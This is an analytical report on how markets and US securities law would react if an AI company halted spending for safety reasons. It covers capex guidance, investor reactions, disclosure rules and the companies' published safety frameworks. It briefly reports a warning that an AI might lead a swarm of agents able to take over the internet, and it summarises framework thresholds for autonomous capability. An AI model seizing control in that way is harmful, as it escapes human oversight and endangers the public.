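| October 2026 | Microsoft | 2026 cut from 175 to 170 | About +2.5%, after hours | Azure growth above expectations |

The figures leave out Microsoft's July 2026 reduction in spending guidance to $175 billion because it came from a change in lease accounting rather than a cut in planned spending. They also aren't adjusted for moves in the broader market, and an after-hours move can shrink or reverse by the next day's close.

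### Meta's reversal in 2022 and 2023

Meta is the clearest case of a large company publicly abandoning a spending plan. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut its annual capex by at least $5 billion, to about $25 billion. Two days later Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, and its shares fell by almost a quarter in a day.

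In November, Meta lowered the top of the range to $37 billion and laid off 11,000 people. In February 2023 it cut the whole range to $30 billion to $33 billion, saying it was moving to a cheaper data-center design that could handle both AI and other work. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called 2023 the company's "year of efficiency". The shares rose 23.3 percent the next day.

The February cut lowered the midpoint of Meta's spending range by $4 billion, while its market value rose by about $90 billion. A one-year saving of that size can't explain the gain. Investors were also responding to the buybacks and the revenue, and probably to a sign that management would spend more carefully for years. Meta cut the range again in July 2023, to $27–30 billion, and the shares rose 4.4 percent. In October it lowered the top of the range by $1 billion and the shares fell 3.7 percent, but it had also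 warned that advertising was softening.

Investors welcomed Meta's cut to its October 2022 spending forecast, which is the strongest piece of evidence against the view that they treat such forecasts as promises. But the episode is a limited guide to how they would react to a safety halt, because Meta's shareholders had asked for the cut and had considered the planned spending wasteful from the start. An AI company that halted during a shortage of computing power would be giving up spending that many of its shareholders wanted.

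### Why similar forecasts led to opposite reactions

On January 28, 2026, Meta and Microsoft surprised investors with the size of their spending. The next day Meta's shares rose 10.4 percent, while Microsoft's fell 10 percent, their worst day since 2020. Sherwood News' *For hyperscalers like Amazon, how much capex is too much?* reports that some observers attributed the difference to sales. Meta forecast revenue growth of roughly 30 percent for the current quarter, compared with the 20 percent or so that analysts had expected. Microsoft's forecast was close to analysts' expectations, and Azure's sales seemed weak to them.

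Investors may also have worried about Microsoft's reliance on payments from OpenAI, which accounted for about 45 percent of the work that Microsoft's customers had contracted for at the time. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, told Sherwood News that Meta's growth was "conceptually more predictable" because it did not depend on a private company in this way.

Microsoft's fall is also the only one in the table that followed guidance for lower capex, and that guidance had no visible effect on the shares.

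A week later Alphabet gave a capex forecast whose midpoint was $64 billion, or 55 percent, above the consensus. Half an hour after the results, its shares were up about 1 percent. If investors reacted to capex surprises alone, this should have been the biggest move of the earnings season. But Alphabet had also beaten expectations for sales and profit, and Pichai presented the spending as a response to growth that had already happened.

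The same contrast had appeared in October 2025, when Alphabet and Meta raised their 2025 forecasts on the same evening. The next day Alphabet rose 2.5 percent and Meta fell 11.3 percent. It appeared again in April 2026, when Meta's shares dropped more than 6 percent after hours while Alphabet's and Amazon's rose. Gerut (2026), in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*, attributes the difference partly to growth in Alphabet's and Amazon's cloud businesses. Investors can see a cloud company's new servers turn into sales within a few quarters. Meta puts most of its computing power into its own products, so investors have little direct evidence of the return.

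When someone on the call asked Zuckerberg what he was watching to make sure the investment would pay off, he said "That's a very technical question" and added that Meta had no precise plan for how each product would grow. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Gerut that the fall in Meta's share price was a clear reaction to the higher capex guidance and that investors were becoming frustrated with how much cash Meta was burning. Meta had just reported a good quarter, so April 2026 is the clearest example in the table of investors objecting to an increase in planned spending.

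A building halt would cut capex immediately and slow growth some quarters later. These cases suggest that investors would welcome the saving, especially at Meta, but that investors in a cloud company would care more about the lost growth.

### Alphabet's worst day

On October 28, 2026, Alphabet left its capex forecast unchanged from July. The next day its Class A shares fell 12.6 percent, their largest one-day drop since they began trading more than 20 years earlier, according to AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). The company lost nearly $500 billion in market value (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*).

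Alphabet's shares fell on a day when four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose and bond yields eased, so the wider market doesn't explain the drop. The company had reported slower growth than analysts expected and had burned through more cash. AP linked the reaction to doubts about whether Alphabet's AI investments would pay off.

Keeping to its guidance therefore did not protect Alphabet's share price. Some investors probably wanted a spending cut, but investors seem to have been more worried about growth. If Alphabet had cancelled all the spending left in its 2026 forecast, at no cost, it would have saved less than a sixth of what its shareholders lost in a day. A loss that large makes sense only if investors had lowered their expectations for many years of profit.

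Worries about spending had been moving large technology companies' shares for months, even between earnings reports. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) describes falls in Alphabet's and Amazon's shares on June 22, weeks before either was due to report. In late July, the seven largest technology stocks lost $787 billion in one day after Alphabet and Tesla disclosed heavy spending. Revell's *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (2026) also attributes the drop to uncertainty about the war in Iran.

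### What researchers found at ordinary companies

A 1985 event study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found a different reaction to cuts. It covered several hundred capital-spending announcements by US companies between 1975 and 1981, and compared each share's return around the announcement with the return that the movement of the whole market would predict. Industrial companies' shares rose on average by about a percentage point more than expected when the companies announced higher spending, and fell when they announced lower spending. Announcements by public utilities had no clear effect, as one would expect if regulators held the return on new plant close to the cost of capital.

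The average industrial company in that study probably cut its spending because its prospects had worsened. Investors who sold were learning about demand, which could explain the selling whether or not they cared that the company had broken its plan.

McConnell and Muscarella also found an exception among oil companies, whose shares fell when they announced more spending on exploration and rose when they announced less. Michael Jensen used this result in a 1986 paper on free cash flow. He argued that the oil companies had more cash than good projects, that managers preferred to spend it on exploration anyway, and that investors were relieved when they stopped. Meta in 2022 looks much like one of Jensen's oil companies. Microsoft in late 2026, with customers waiting for capacity, looks more like the industrial companies, whose shares fell when they cut back.

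In a 2004 study, Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie looked at longer periods. They compared each company's capital spending, as a share of its sales, with its own average over the previous three years. A company that usually spent 15 percent of its sales and then spent 30 percent counted as having doubled its investment. Shares of the companies with the largest increases later returned roughly 2 percent a year less than those of similar companies. The effect was stronger among companies with plenty of cash flow and little debt, whose managers had the most freedom to overspend. It was significant only in periods when hostile takeovers, which threaten wasteful managers with dismissal, were less common.

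All four companies have raised capex far faster than sales, and none is a plausible takeover target. On this evidence, their shareholders might do better in the long run if the companies spent less. But Titman and his colleagues studied averages over thousands of companies, and their data end in the 1990s. An effect of 2 percent a year would also be hard to notice among daily moves of 10 percent, and an executive deciding whether to halt would see the daily moves first.

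### The market's reaction to the slowdown call of September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the development of their most advanced models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him over the weekend. When markets opened on Monday, September 14, investors had this news to react to and no new quarterly results from the four companies, so that day's trading is the closest thing so far to a test of how investors would respond to a halt.

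*Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives prices from that morning. The chipmakers' closing prices come from a Korean market report, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026), and the four companies' closing prices come from *美股收评：三大指数小幅收跌，康宁跌超13%* (钛媒体).

| Company or index | Morning of September 14 | Close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Over −3% | −3.4% |
| AMD | −5 to −6% | −4.4% |
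| Intel | −5 to −6% | −5.6% |
| Marvell | −5 to −6% | −7.3% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Almost −6% | −5.9% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | +3.2% |
| Meta | About +1.4% | +2.7% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | +2.0% |
| Amazon | About −1.6% | −1.3% |

The split between suppliers and spenders widened during the day. Makers of optical parts for data centers fell the most, with Corning down more than 13 percent and Coherent more than 12 percent. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reports a 10.7 percent fall in Tokyo for SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, and a 3.3 percent fall in South Korea's main index, where two memory-chip makers weigh heavily. Yet the S&P 500 lost only 0.5 percent, and more of its stocks rose than fell.

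Other news was bad that day too. Brent crude approached $110 a barrel, the yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the odds of a Federal Reserve rate rise that week at 88 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which was a separate reason to sell SoftBank. Expensive oil and higher interest rates could explain some of the general decline, but they explain much less of the split, because higher borrowing costs should also have hurt companies that were borrowing to build data centers.

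The reaction didn't last long, at least for the market as a whole. By Friday the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was up 0.72 percent for the week and the S&P 500 was down 0.08 percent, according to 钛媒体.

Prices that day also reflected only a greater chance of a slowdown. If investors raised the probability of a real one by 10 percentage points, and this alone caused the moves, then a certain slowdown would move prices about ten times as much, with the chip index falling around 59 percent and Alphabet rising around 32 percent. If they raised the probability by 25 points, the chip index would fall 23 percent and Alphabet would rise 13 percent. Nobody knows the true number, so the day is much better evidence about who would gain and lose than about how much.

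Luria, head of technology research at the broker D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors had seen a slowdown. He told Roytburg that no lab had announced a moratorium on training and that "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". The October capex forecasts hardly changed, which fits his view.

### Two explanations for the split

Luria also explained why the big spenders could do well in a slowdown. As long as AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will build more data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, he said, "They'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Revenue and profit could keep rising as customers filled the existing data centers, while capex fell and cash flow jumped. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it slowed warehouse construction, kept using the warehouses it had, and saw its cash flow surge.

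Some fund managers had been preparing for slower spending growth since the summer, though not out of concern for safety. *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) reported in July that several had sold chip shares and bought shares in the big spenders. One of them, Alexis Bossard of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management, expected an end to capex increases to be "a relief" for the spenders and bad news for chipmakers. UBS was then forecasting that capex growth would slow from 76 percent in 2026 to 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was more cautious in a Chinese-language Xinhua report on September 14. He thought slower capex growth might hurt earnings, but that better free cash flow would give valuations some support.

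Dan Ives, a prominent technology analyst, did not think spending was in danger. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, software companies, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing and that the Chinese lab Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion. On his account, Meta's shares should rise because its rivals would have slowed down, and Meta would have a strong reason to keep spending.

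Under both accounts, chipmakers should do worse than the big spenders if investors believe in a slowdown, though Ives thought investors who sold chip shares were mistaken. Amazon's share price helps distinguish the two accounts. The company had the largest capex forecast of the four and deeply negative free cash flow, so it had the most to gain from spending less. If Luria's mechanism had driven prices, its shares should have done best, but they were the only ones to fall. Amazon's cloud business depends partly on renting computing power to developers such as Anthropic, and few people see its own models as contenders for the lead. So it would lose sales if Anthropic slowed, and would gain little from the chance to catch up.

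Software shares also fit Ives's account. Intuit rose 5.5 percent, Adobe 5.3 percent and Autodesk 7.8 percent, after investors had feared for months that AI companies would take the software companies' customers. None of the three spends nearly as much on capex as the four companies, so they had little to save by cutting it. Microsoft also sells a lot of software, and Alphabet's search engine competes with ChatGPT, so part of these two companies' gains may have been relief that dangerous competitors would be weaker.

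Still, Alphabet also sells computing power to Anthropic, and its shares rose the most. Four companies and one day of trading are too little evidence to choose between the two explanations, and both probably contributed. The difference matters because a company could get the gain Luria describes by deciding on its own to build less, whereas the gain Ives describes depends on someone else slowing down. If a company halted alone, that second gain would go to others.

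### Discipline, weak demand and danger

When a company lowers its spending forecast, investors have to work out why. They might see the cut as discipline, meaning that the company could have spent more but decided the last few billion weren't worth it. Investors read Meta's cut this way in February 2023. In October 2026, the market veteran Ed Yardeni applied a similar idea to the whole industry. He argued that shortages of capital and electricity, and political opposition to data centers, were "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", because companies with less money to spend would choose their projects better. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, also reports his warning that stocks could fall further if any of these constraints worsened. Yardeni expected the big companies to keep their access to finance and keep spending, so he was praising a limit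 on growth rather than a halt.

If investors conclude instead that a company has stopped attracting customers, they will lower their forecasts for years ahead. Investors seem to have reacted this way to the industrial companies that McConnell and Muscarella studied. Alphabet's fall in October 2026 shows how severe the reaction can be even when capex guidance stays the same. Microsoft easily avoided it that month because Azure was growing fast and late deliveries had caused its capex cut.

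No listed AI company has yet cut its capex because of danger from AI. OpenAI shelved a model in September, but it had no public share price. Such a cut by a listed company would be unfamiliar to investors, who would want to know whether the danger was specific to one company's model or common to all of them, whether regulators would extend the halt, whether customers could sue, and when building would start again.

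If a company with growing sales cut spending because of the danger of AI, the cut might at first look like discipline, since cash flow would improve within a quarter and the company could keep serving its customers. If the company could show evidence of the danger, as in Brandenburger and Polak's model, investors would have less reason to suspect weak demand. But convincing evidence could also make them fear for the whole business. On September 14, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose 12 to 14 percent, according to a dpa-AFX report on BÖRSE ONLINE, which attributed the rise to worries about the pace of AI. Investors had taken Amodei's warning seriously enough to buy shares in companies that protect against AI attacks. They had not yet had to consider what such an attack would do to the company whose model carried it out.

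A company could most easily explain a slowdown to analysts if an outside restriction had caused it. In July 2026, New York halted construction of large new data centers for one year, the first US state to do so. A company that dropped a project there could cite the law, and analysts would have no reason to suspect weak demand from its customers. If a company instead stopped voluntarily because of the dangers of AI, analysts would have only its own account of them.

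### Halting alone and halting together

Luria said that the companies would "all" stop building, and that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow down. The market reaction in September is therefore evidence about a slowdown across the whole industry. There are good reasons to think a company that halted alone would fare worse.

The invented company from the discussion of revenue forecasts shows why. Its half-year halt saved $50 billion but lowered the next year's profit by $5.25 billion. If every competitor stopped as well, computing power would become scarcer and the company could raise its prices. An increase of about 4.4 percent on $120 billion of revenue would recover the lost $5.25 billion at almost no extra cost, and the company would still have the $50 billion it saved.

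| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Original plan | Halts alone | All halt, prices up 4.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capex this year | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cloud revenue next year | 137.5 | 120 | 125.25 |
| Cloud profit next year | 41.25 | 36 | 41.25 |

A company that halted alone could not count on higher prices, because its rivals would keep adding capacity and its customers could move to them, perhaps permanently, when space became available. Even if the companies all halted together, long contracts would limit the price increase, and some customers would buy less. Competitors who agreed to restrict capacity might also break antitrust law, so the companies would be safer if a government imposed the halt.

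The difference between one company stopping and all of them stopping would be just as large for suppliers. If one company stopped during a shortage, Nvidia could sell the cancelled chips to another buyer, and its shares might hardly move. The shareholders of the company that stopped would bear nearly all the loss. If every company stopped, Nvidia would have no other buyers of that size, and the loss would pass to chipmakers, builders, optical-parts makers and their investors in Korea, Japan and elsewhere. Smaller cloud companies that borrow heavily to build would be in trouble too, and customers would pay higher prices.

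Suppliers' shareholders are exposed to a slowdown because their expectations are already high. In September Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the slowdown debate a new and considerable risk for the chip industry. He did not expect a massive slowdown, but said companies could meet the market's expectations only if the data center build-out went extremely well. Madeleine Ronner of the fund manager DWS told Masoni in July that investors' private forecasts of 2027 capex were well above analysts' published forecasts. If that was still true in early 2027, company guidance that only matched the published forecasts would disappoint investors, and a halt would damage chip shares far more than one would expect from those forecasts.

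Many shareholders would own both companies that gain from a slowdown and companies that lose. An index fund that owns Microsoft also owns Nvidia, so on September 14 its gains on one offset some of its losses on the other, and it fell about 0.5 percent. A diversified investor therefore has less reason to reward Microsoft for savings that reduce Nvidia's sales, or to punish a company for halting if its customers move to another company she owns.

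Executives are much less diversified. Meta has granted its finance chief and other executives stock options that target a market value of $9.46 trillion, so a long fall in the share price would cost them personally. In October 2026 Meta also planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares. If a halt lowered the price by 10 percent before the sale, Meta would have to issue about 11 percent more shares to raise the same amount, though it would need less money if it had stopped building. Zuckerberg could wait for the price to recover because he controls a majority of Meta's votes, so unhappy shareholders could sell but not remove him.

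## Whether the law treats guidance as a promise

Shareholders who cannot remove an executive can still sue. When a US company's share price drops suddenly, investors often bring a class action under Rule 10b-5, which forbids misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares. To win, they must prove, among other things, that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result.

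A missed forecast doesn't meet that test by itself. If an executive tells investors in February that the company will spend $200 billion, and believes it, a decision in June to spend half as much does not make her statement a lie. Guidance isn't a contract either, so investors cannot sue simply because the company changed its plans. Courts also give directors wide freedom to make business decisions, so the halt itself would be hard to challenge. The legal risk comes mostly from what executives tell investors before they announce the halt.

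### The safe harbor

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995 through a safe harbor, section 78u-5 in title 15 of the U.S. Code. Such rules aim to let companies publish projections in good faith "without fear of open-ended liability," according to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). The safe harbor covers "forward-looking statements," which explicitly include projections of capital expenditures, revenue, earnings and dividends, as well as management's plans for future operations. It therefore covers both a dollar figure and a plan to open 30 data centers.

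A company can defeat an investor's suit over a forecast in two main ways. It can show that it identified the forecast as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. It also wins if the investor fails to prove that an executive officer who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading, and proof of recklessness is not enough.

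On a call, the speaker can warn listeners that results might differ and refer them to a document that lists the reasons, without reading out every risk. Microsoft did this in July 2026, before Hood gave the $175 billion forecast. Jonathan Neilson, who hosts the calls, referred listeners to the company's press release and its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. He added, "We do not undertake any duty to update any forward-looking statement." He had used the same words on the previous call.

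The protection applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still act against a company. It also excludes forecasts in financial statements and forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic therefore could not rely on it for the spending plans in its IPO filing, although an older, judge-made doctrine protects forecasts with adequate warnings.

The safe harbor also helps companies end lawsuits early. If a company asks for summary judgment on this ground, the court must pause most discovery, the stage when investors can demand internal documents. A company with a good defense may never have to hand over its emails about a dangerous model.

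### Present facts and known falsehoods

The safe harbor can protect a forecast such as "We expect to spend $200 billion this year," but no warning about the future protects a statement of present fact such as "Our sites are on schedule." In an early survey, the law firm Paul Weiss counted 14 rulings in fifteen months in which courts refused the safe harbor because the company had described the present or the past. Executives tend to make both kinds of statement together. Hood's capex forecasts, for example, come with remarks about current demand and capacity, and an investor could sue over those remarks even if the safe harbor protected the forecasts.

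Repeating guidance after deciding to halt is riskier still. Suppose the board has voted to stop building, and the finance chief then repeats the $200 billion forecast with the usual warnings, knowing it is false. Courts disagree on whether the warnings protect her. In *In re Cutera* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit read the "or" in the statute literally and held that adequate warnings are enough, whatever the speaker knew. The Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington, where all four companies have their headquarters. But in *Lormand v. US Unwired* (2009), the Fifth Circuit refused the safe harbor to executives who had allegedly known that their statements were misleading.

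She would be taking a serious risk even in the Ninth Circuit, because the warnings have to be meaningful. A warning that plans might change is misleading if they have already changed. Alphabet had a similar problem after Google found in 2018 that a software bug had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Alphabet said in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let a shareholder suit over those reports go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

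Warnings may also fail to protect a company if they omit the risk that matters. According to Paul Weiss, the appeals court in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004) allowed discovery into whether a company's warnings were adequate, unless they had named the risk that occurred. A company that had warned only about late chips and weak demand might face similar discovery after a safety halt. Paul Weiss found that *Asher* had not ruined the safe harbor, though some lawyers had feared it would.

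Companies respond to cases like these by listing every hazard they can think of. In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, complained that risk factors are "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and suggested a shared repository of general risks so that each company would not have to repeat them. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes the idea. It had not become a formal proposal by September, judging by the list in Haughey (2026), in *Securities Alert*.

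The knowledge test also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep safety researchers and finance staff apart. The company is safer in court if its finance chief hasn't heard about an alarming safety result when she repeats the forecast, but finance staff most need to hear from the researchers when there is such a result.

### Whether a company must correct old guidance

If the finance chief says nothing more, investors may go on relying on her old forecast. The safe harbor doesn't require her to update it, but it also doesn't remove any duty to update that arises elsewhere in securities law. Courts disagree about whether such a duty exists.

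In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), investors argued that an engine maker should have corrected optimistic statements about its warranty costs. The Seventh Circuit held that the company had no such duty. The court reasoned that a statement is fraudulent or honest when the speaker makes it, and that later events cannot change that.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told investors that it aimed to keep debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of total capital. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, which would push the figure to about 80 percent, but did not withdraw the guideline. The court let the investors' claim proceed because a jury could find that Quaker should have told them the guideline was no longer reliable once the deal made it so.

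Earlier that year, however, the same court had held in a case against Burlington Coat Factory that an ordinary earnings forecast creates no duty to update. Capex guidance resembles Quaker's debt policy in that management chooses how much to spend, whereas earnings depend heavily on customers. But it also resembles an earnings forecast because companies revise it routinely, so investors have less reason to rely on it than on a long-standing debt policy. A Third Circuit judge would probably excuse a company for not immediately announcing a $5 billion cut, but would be less likely to excuse silence about a complete halt, which looks much more like the Snapple deal.

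The US Supreme Court narrowed one route to such suits in 2024. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, it held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. The Court did not decide whether an old forecast becomes a half-truth when circumstances change. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York federal judge let part of a suit against the health company CVS proceed on "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its use of AI.

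A disclaimer like Microsoft's helps a company that stays silent, because the company has told investors not to expect updates. It would not help much if the company repeated the forecast, because that would be a new statement.

### A hypothetical halt in 2027

The timeline below follows an invented company that, like the four companies, is listed on Nasdaq. In February 2027, it forecasts capex of $200 billion for the year.

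| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 29 | The company repeats its forecast on the earnings call | Safe harbor applies; executives believe the figure |
| May 20 | Internal tests find a danger | No automatic filing; people who know must not trade |
| May 27 | The finance chief meets analysts at a conference | Regulation FD applies; she should not repeat the forecast |
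| June 7 | The board stops construction | Nasdaq expects prompt disclosure; a filing deadline may start to run |
| June 11 | Four business days have passed | Form 8-K is due if the halt brings material exit costs or impairments |
| July 29 | Next earnings call and quarterly report | The company must discuss likely effects on its business |

US companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports. The form's list of events includes serious cybersecurity incidents but not dangerous test results, so the company has no filing to make on May 20 unless the model also caused such an incident. But executives who know about the danger cannot lawfully trade the company's shares, and the company should stop buying or selling them. A company in the middle of a large share sale, like the one Meta was planning in October 2026, would have to choose quickly between disclosing the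 danger and suspending the sale.

A week later, at the conference, an analyst privately asks the finance chief whether the $200 billion forecast still stands. Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, bars a company from giving important information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it before the public has it. Privately confirming an old forecast can break the rule, because the analyst learns that the forecast hasn't changed since April. In this case, a "yes" might also mislead the analyst. The finance chief's safest answer is that the company doesn't discuss guidance between earnings calls. That answer works best if she has always given it.

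If she let the news slip by accident, Regulation FD would require the company to publish it within 24 hours or before the next day's trading began, whichever was later. The rule would not normally stop the company from warning regulators or rival developers about the danger, since it mainly covers disclosures to market professionals and shareholders. The SEC can sue over a breach of the rule alone, but investors cannot.

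After the board's vote on June 7, two items on Form 8-K may apply. Item 2.05, on exit costs, applies if the board commits the company to a plan to abandon or dispose of operations and expects material charges. The company then has four business days to report the plan, the reasons for it, the expected completion date, and an estimate of each major type of cost. If it can't yet estimate the costs, it can report them later. Item 2.06 applies if the board or an authorized officer concludes that accounting rules require a material impairment, which is a large reduction in the value at which the company carries its assets. If they reach that conclusion while preparing the next quarterly report, they can disclose it there instead.

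A temporary halt may trigger neither item. A company that still intends to finish its data centers has not committed to an exit plan, and it may not have to write them down. Under US accounting rules, it first compares an asset's book value with all the cash it expects the asset to bring in, without discounting for delay. Suppose it has spent $2 billion on a half-built data center that needs another $3 billion and will then bring in $8 billion over its life. The expected net cash is $5 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion book value, so a two-year delay alone causes no write-down. If the board decides never to finish the building and can sell it for $500 million, the company must write off $1.5 billion.

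The pressure to announce a pause quickly comes mostly from Nasdaq, which tells companies to disclose important information promptly except in unusual circumstances, and from the fact that suppliers and construction crews would hear within hours that work had stopped. The company would probably withdraw its forecast in a press release that evening.

A company that halted scaling because of a danger could keep the technical details private, but it would have to be honest about the reason. Telling investors that it was pausing to absorb existing capacity would be a half-truth. Secrecy could become a problem if the halt triggered a Form 8-K filing. The US Attorney General can let a company delay reporting a cybersecurity incident to protect national security, but the form's items on exit costs and impairments contain no such provision.

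By July the quarterly report would have to discuss how the halt was likely to affect revenue and costs. The company would not have to offer a new capex forecast, because guidance is voluntary. An SEC proposal of May 2026 would let companies file reports twice a year instead of quarterly, but it would leave guidance practices unchanged, according to Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026).

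### The suits against Oracle and CoreWeave

Investors have sued two companies over their AI building plans. A shareholder sued Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, in February 2026 for spending more. The previous December, Oracle had added $15 billion to its expected capex without raising its revenue forecast. It had also missed analysts' estimates of revenue growth and reported free cash flow of minus $10 billion. The D&O Diary's *Oracle Hit with Massive AI Infrastructure Related Securities Suit* (2026) noted that most earlier AI-related suits had targeted relatively small companies.

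Kessler Topaz's *Oracle Corporation*, a summary by a law firm that represents investors, describes the amended complaint of July 2026. The plaintiffs accuse Oracle of assuring them that its spending would quickly produce revenue and that it could pay for the expansion, when neither was true. They point to an $18 billion bond sale, $248 billion in lease commitments, and a report that the investment firm Blue Owl had withdrawn from a $10 billion data-center deal. On September 16, Oracle asked the court to dismiss the suit. The court has not yet ruled, and Oracle's last written argument is due on December 18, 2026.

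CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is a closer parallel to a halt because it spent far less than it had forecast. In May 2025 it forecast capex of $20 billion to $23 billion for the year. In November it cut that to $12 billion to $14 billion because a developer was late delivering data centers. It also lowered its revenue forecast by about 3 percent. The next day its chief executive conceded in a television interview that the delays might affect more than one of the developer's sites, and the shares fell 16.3 percent.

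CoreWeave's capex cut was about 40 percent, close to what a half-year halt would cause. In *Masaitis v. CoreWeave, Inc* (2026), filed in January, shareholder Raymond Masaitis alleges that executives overstated the company's ability to serve its customers and played down its reliance on a single data-center supplier, Core Scientific. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that Core Scientific had begun to flag delays nine months before CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast. Despite the size of the cut, he does not accuse the company of breaking a promise to spend.

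CoreWeave has called the claims meritless, and by the end of 2025 it had set aside no money for a material loss, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*. Kessler Topaz still listed the suit as ongoing in October 2026. The latest step it reported was in March, when investors asked the court to choose who would lead the case.

No court has ruled in either suit, so the suits are evidence of what investors complain about, but not of what they can win. In both, the plaintiffs used changes in spending or guidance to argue that executives had hidden existing problems. After a safety halt, investors' lawyers would probably do the same, looking for early test results that worried the company's researchers and for reassurances that executives later gave investors about the models or the building schedule. Nine months of ignored safety warnings would look at least as bad as nine months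 of warnings about late data centers. A company that stopped within weeks of finding the danger, and explained why, would leave the lawyers much less evidence to use.

### Legal damages and the fall in the share price

Even a successful suit would usually recover only a small part of what shareholders lose in a halt. Suppose the invented company has 5 billion shares at $200 each, and they fall 12 percent when it announces the halt. Shareholders lose $24 a share, or $120 billion. Suppose also that the finance chief had publicly repeated the forecast on May 27, when she knew it was no longer true, and that investors then bought 150 million shares before the announcement and kept them.

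If her statement had kept the price $24 too high, those buyers could claim $3.6 billion, or 3 percent of the total loss. US law also caps damages at the difference between what a buyer paid and the average share price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the shares averaged $190 in that time, someone who had paid $200 could recover at most $10 a share, which would reduce the total to $1.5 billion. If she had refused to discuss the forecast, the buyers would have had little basis for a claim, but the shares might have fallen just as far.

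The law therefore does more to deter a secret halt than an open one. A company that stops, says so promptly and gives the real reason can expect a strong defense, though it would probably still be sued, since plaintiffs often sue after any large fall in a share price. It would also have to bear that fall, and analysts might give less weight to its next forecast. Microsoft's lawyers could cite its disclaimer of any duty to update its guidance, but the disclaimer would not help Hood persuade investors to believe her next figure.

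## Whether guidance can allow for a safety halt

Investors would find Hood's first forecast after a halt easier to believe if they had known all along that Microsoft might stop for safety. Microsoft and the other three companies have published the conditions under which they would stop, but only in their safety frameworks, which few investors have reason to read.

### When the four companies say they would stop

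The conditions below come from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Amazon's 2025 framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Company | Condition | Halt it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | It finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Training and release |
| Meta, "critical" risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release would uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent it | Training and release |
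| Meta, "high" risk | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release |
| Google | A model reaches a listed danger level and safeguards leave too much risk | Release, and some internal uses |
| Google | A model reaches a listed danger level and its security against theft is inadequate | Training and release |
| Amazon | A model reaches a critical capability and safeguards are inadequate | Release |

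These conditions all apply to models, and none would require a company to stop buying chips or building data centers. They would conflict with a spending forecast only if a halt lasted long enough to leave machines idle. A halt at Microsoft could last that long, because the company has promised to "pause development and deployment" until safeguards are adequate for the risk, and has set no time limit. It repeated the promise in a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

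Under its safety framework, Microsoft grades each advanced model as low, medium, high or critical risk in three areas: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. A model is critical for autonomy, for example, if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor. Models graded high or critical can't be released until safeguards bring them down to medium. Microsoft starts testing during pretraining, so it could pause well before a model is finished. The framework covers Microsoft's own models and those it substantially retrains, so it would not oblige Microsoft to stop OpenAI from training on Azure.

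Meta was blunter in an earlier version of its framework, where it wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In the current version, which it announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta says it will continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". The practical result may be the same, but Meta now has more room to decide what is acceptable.

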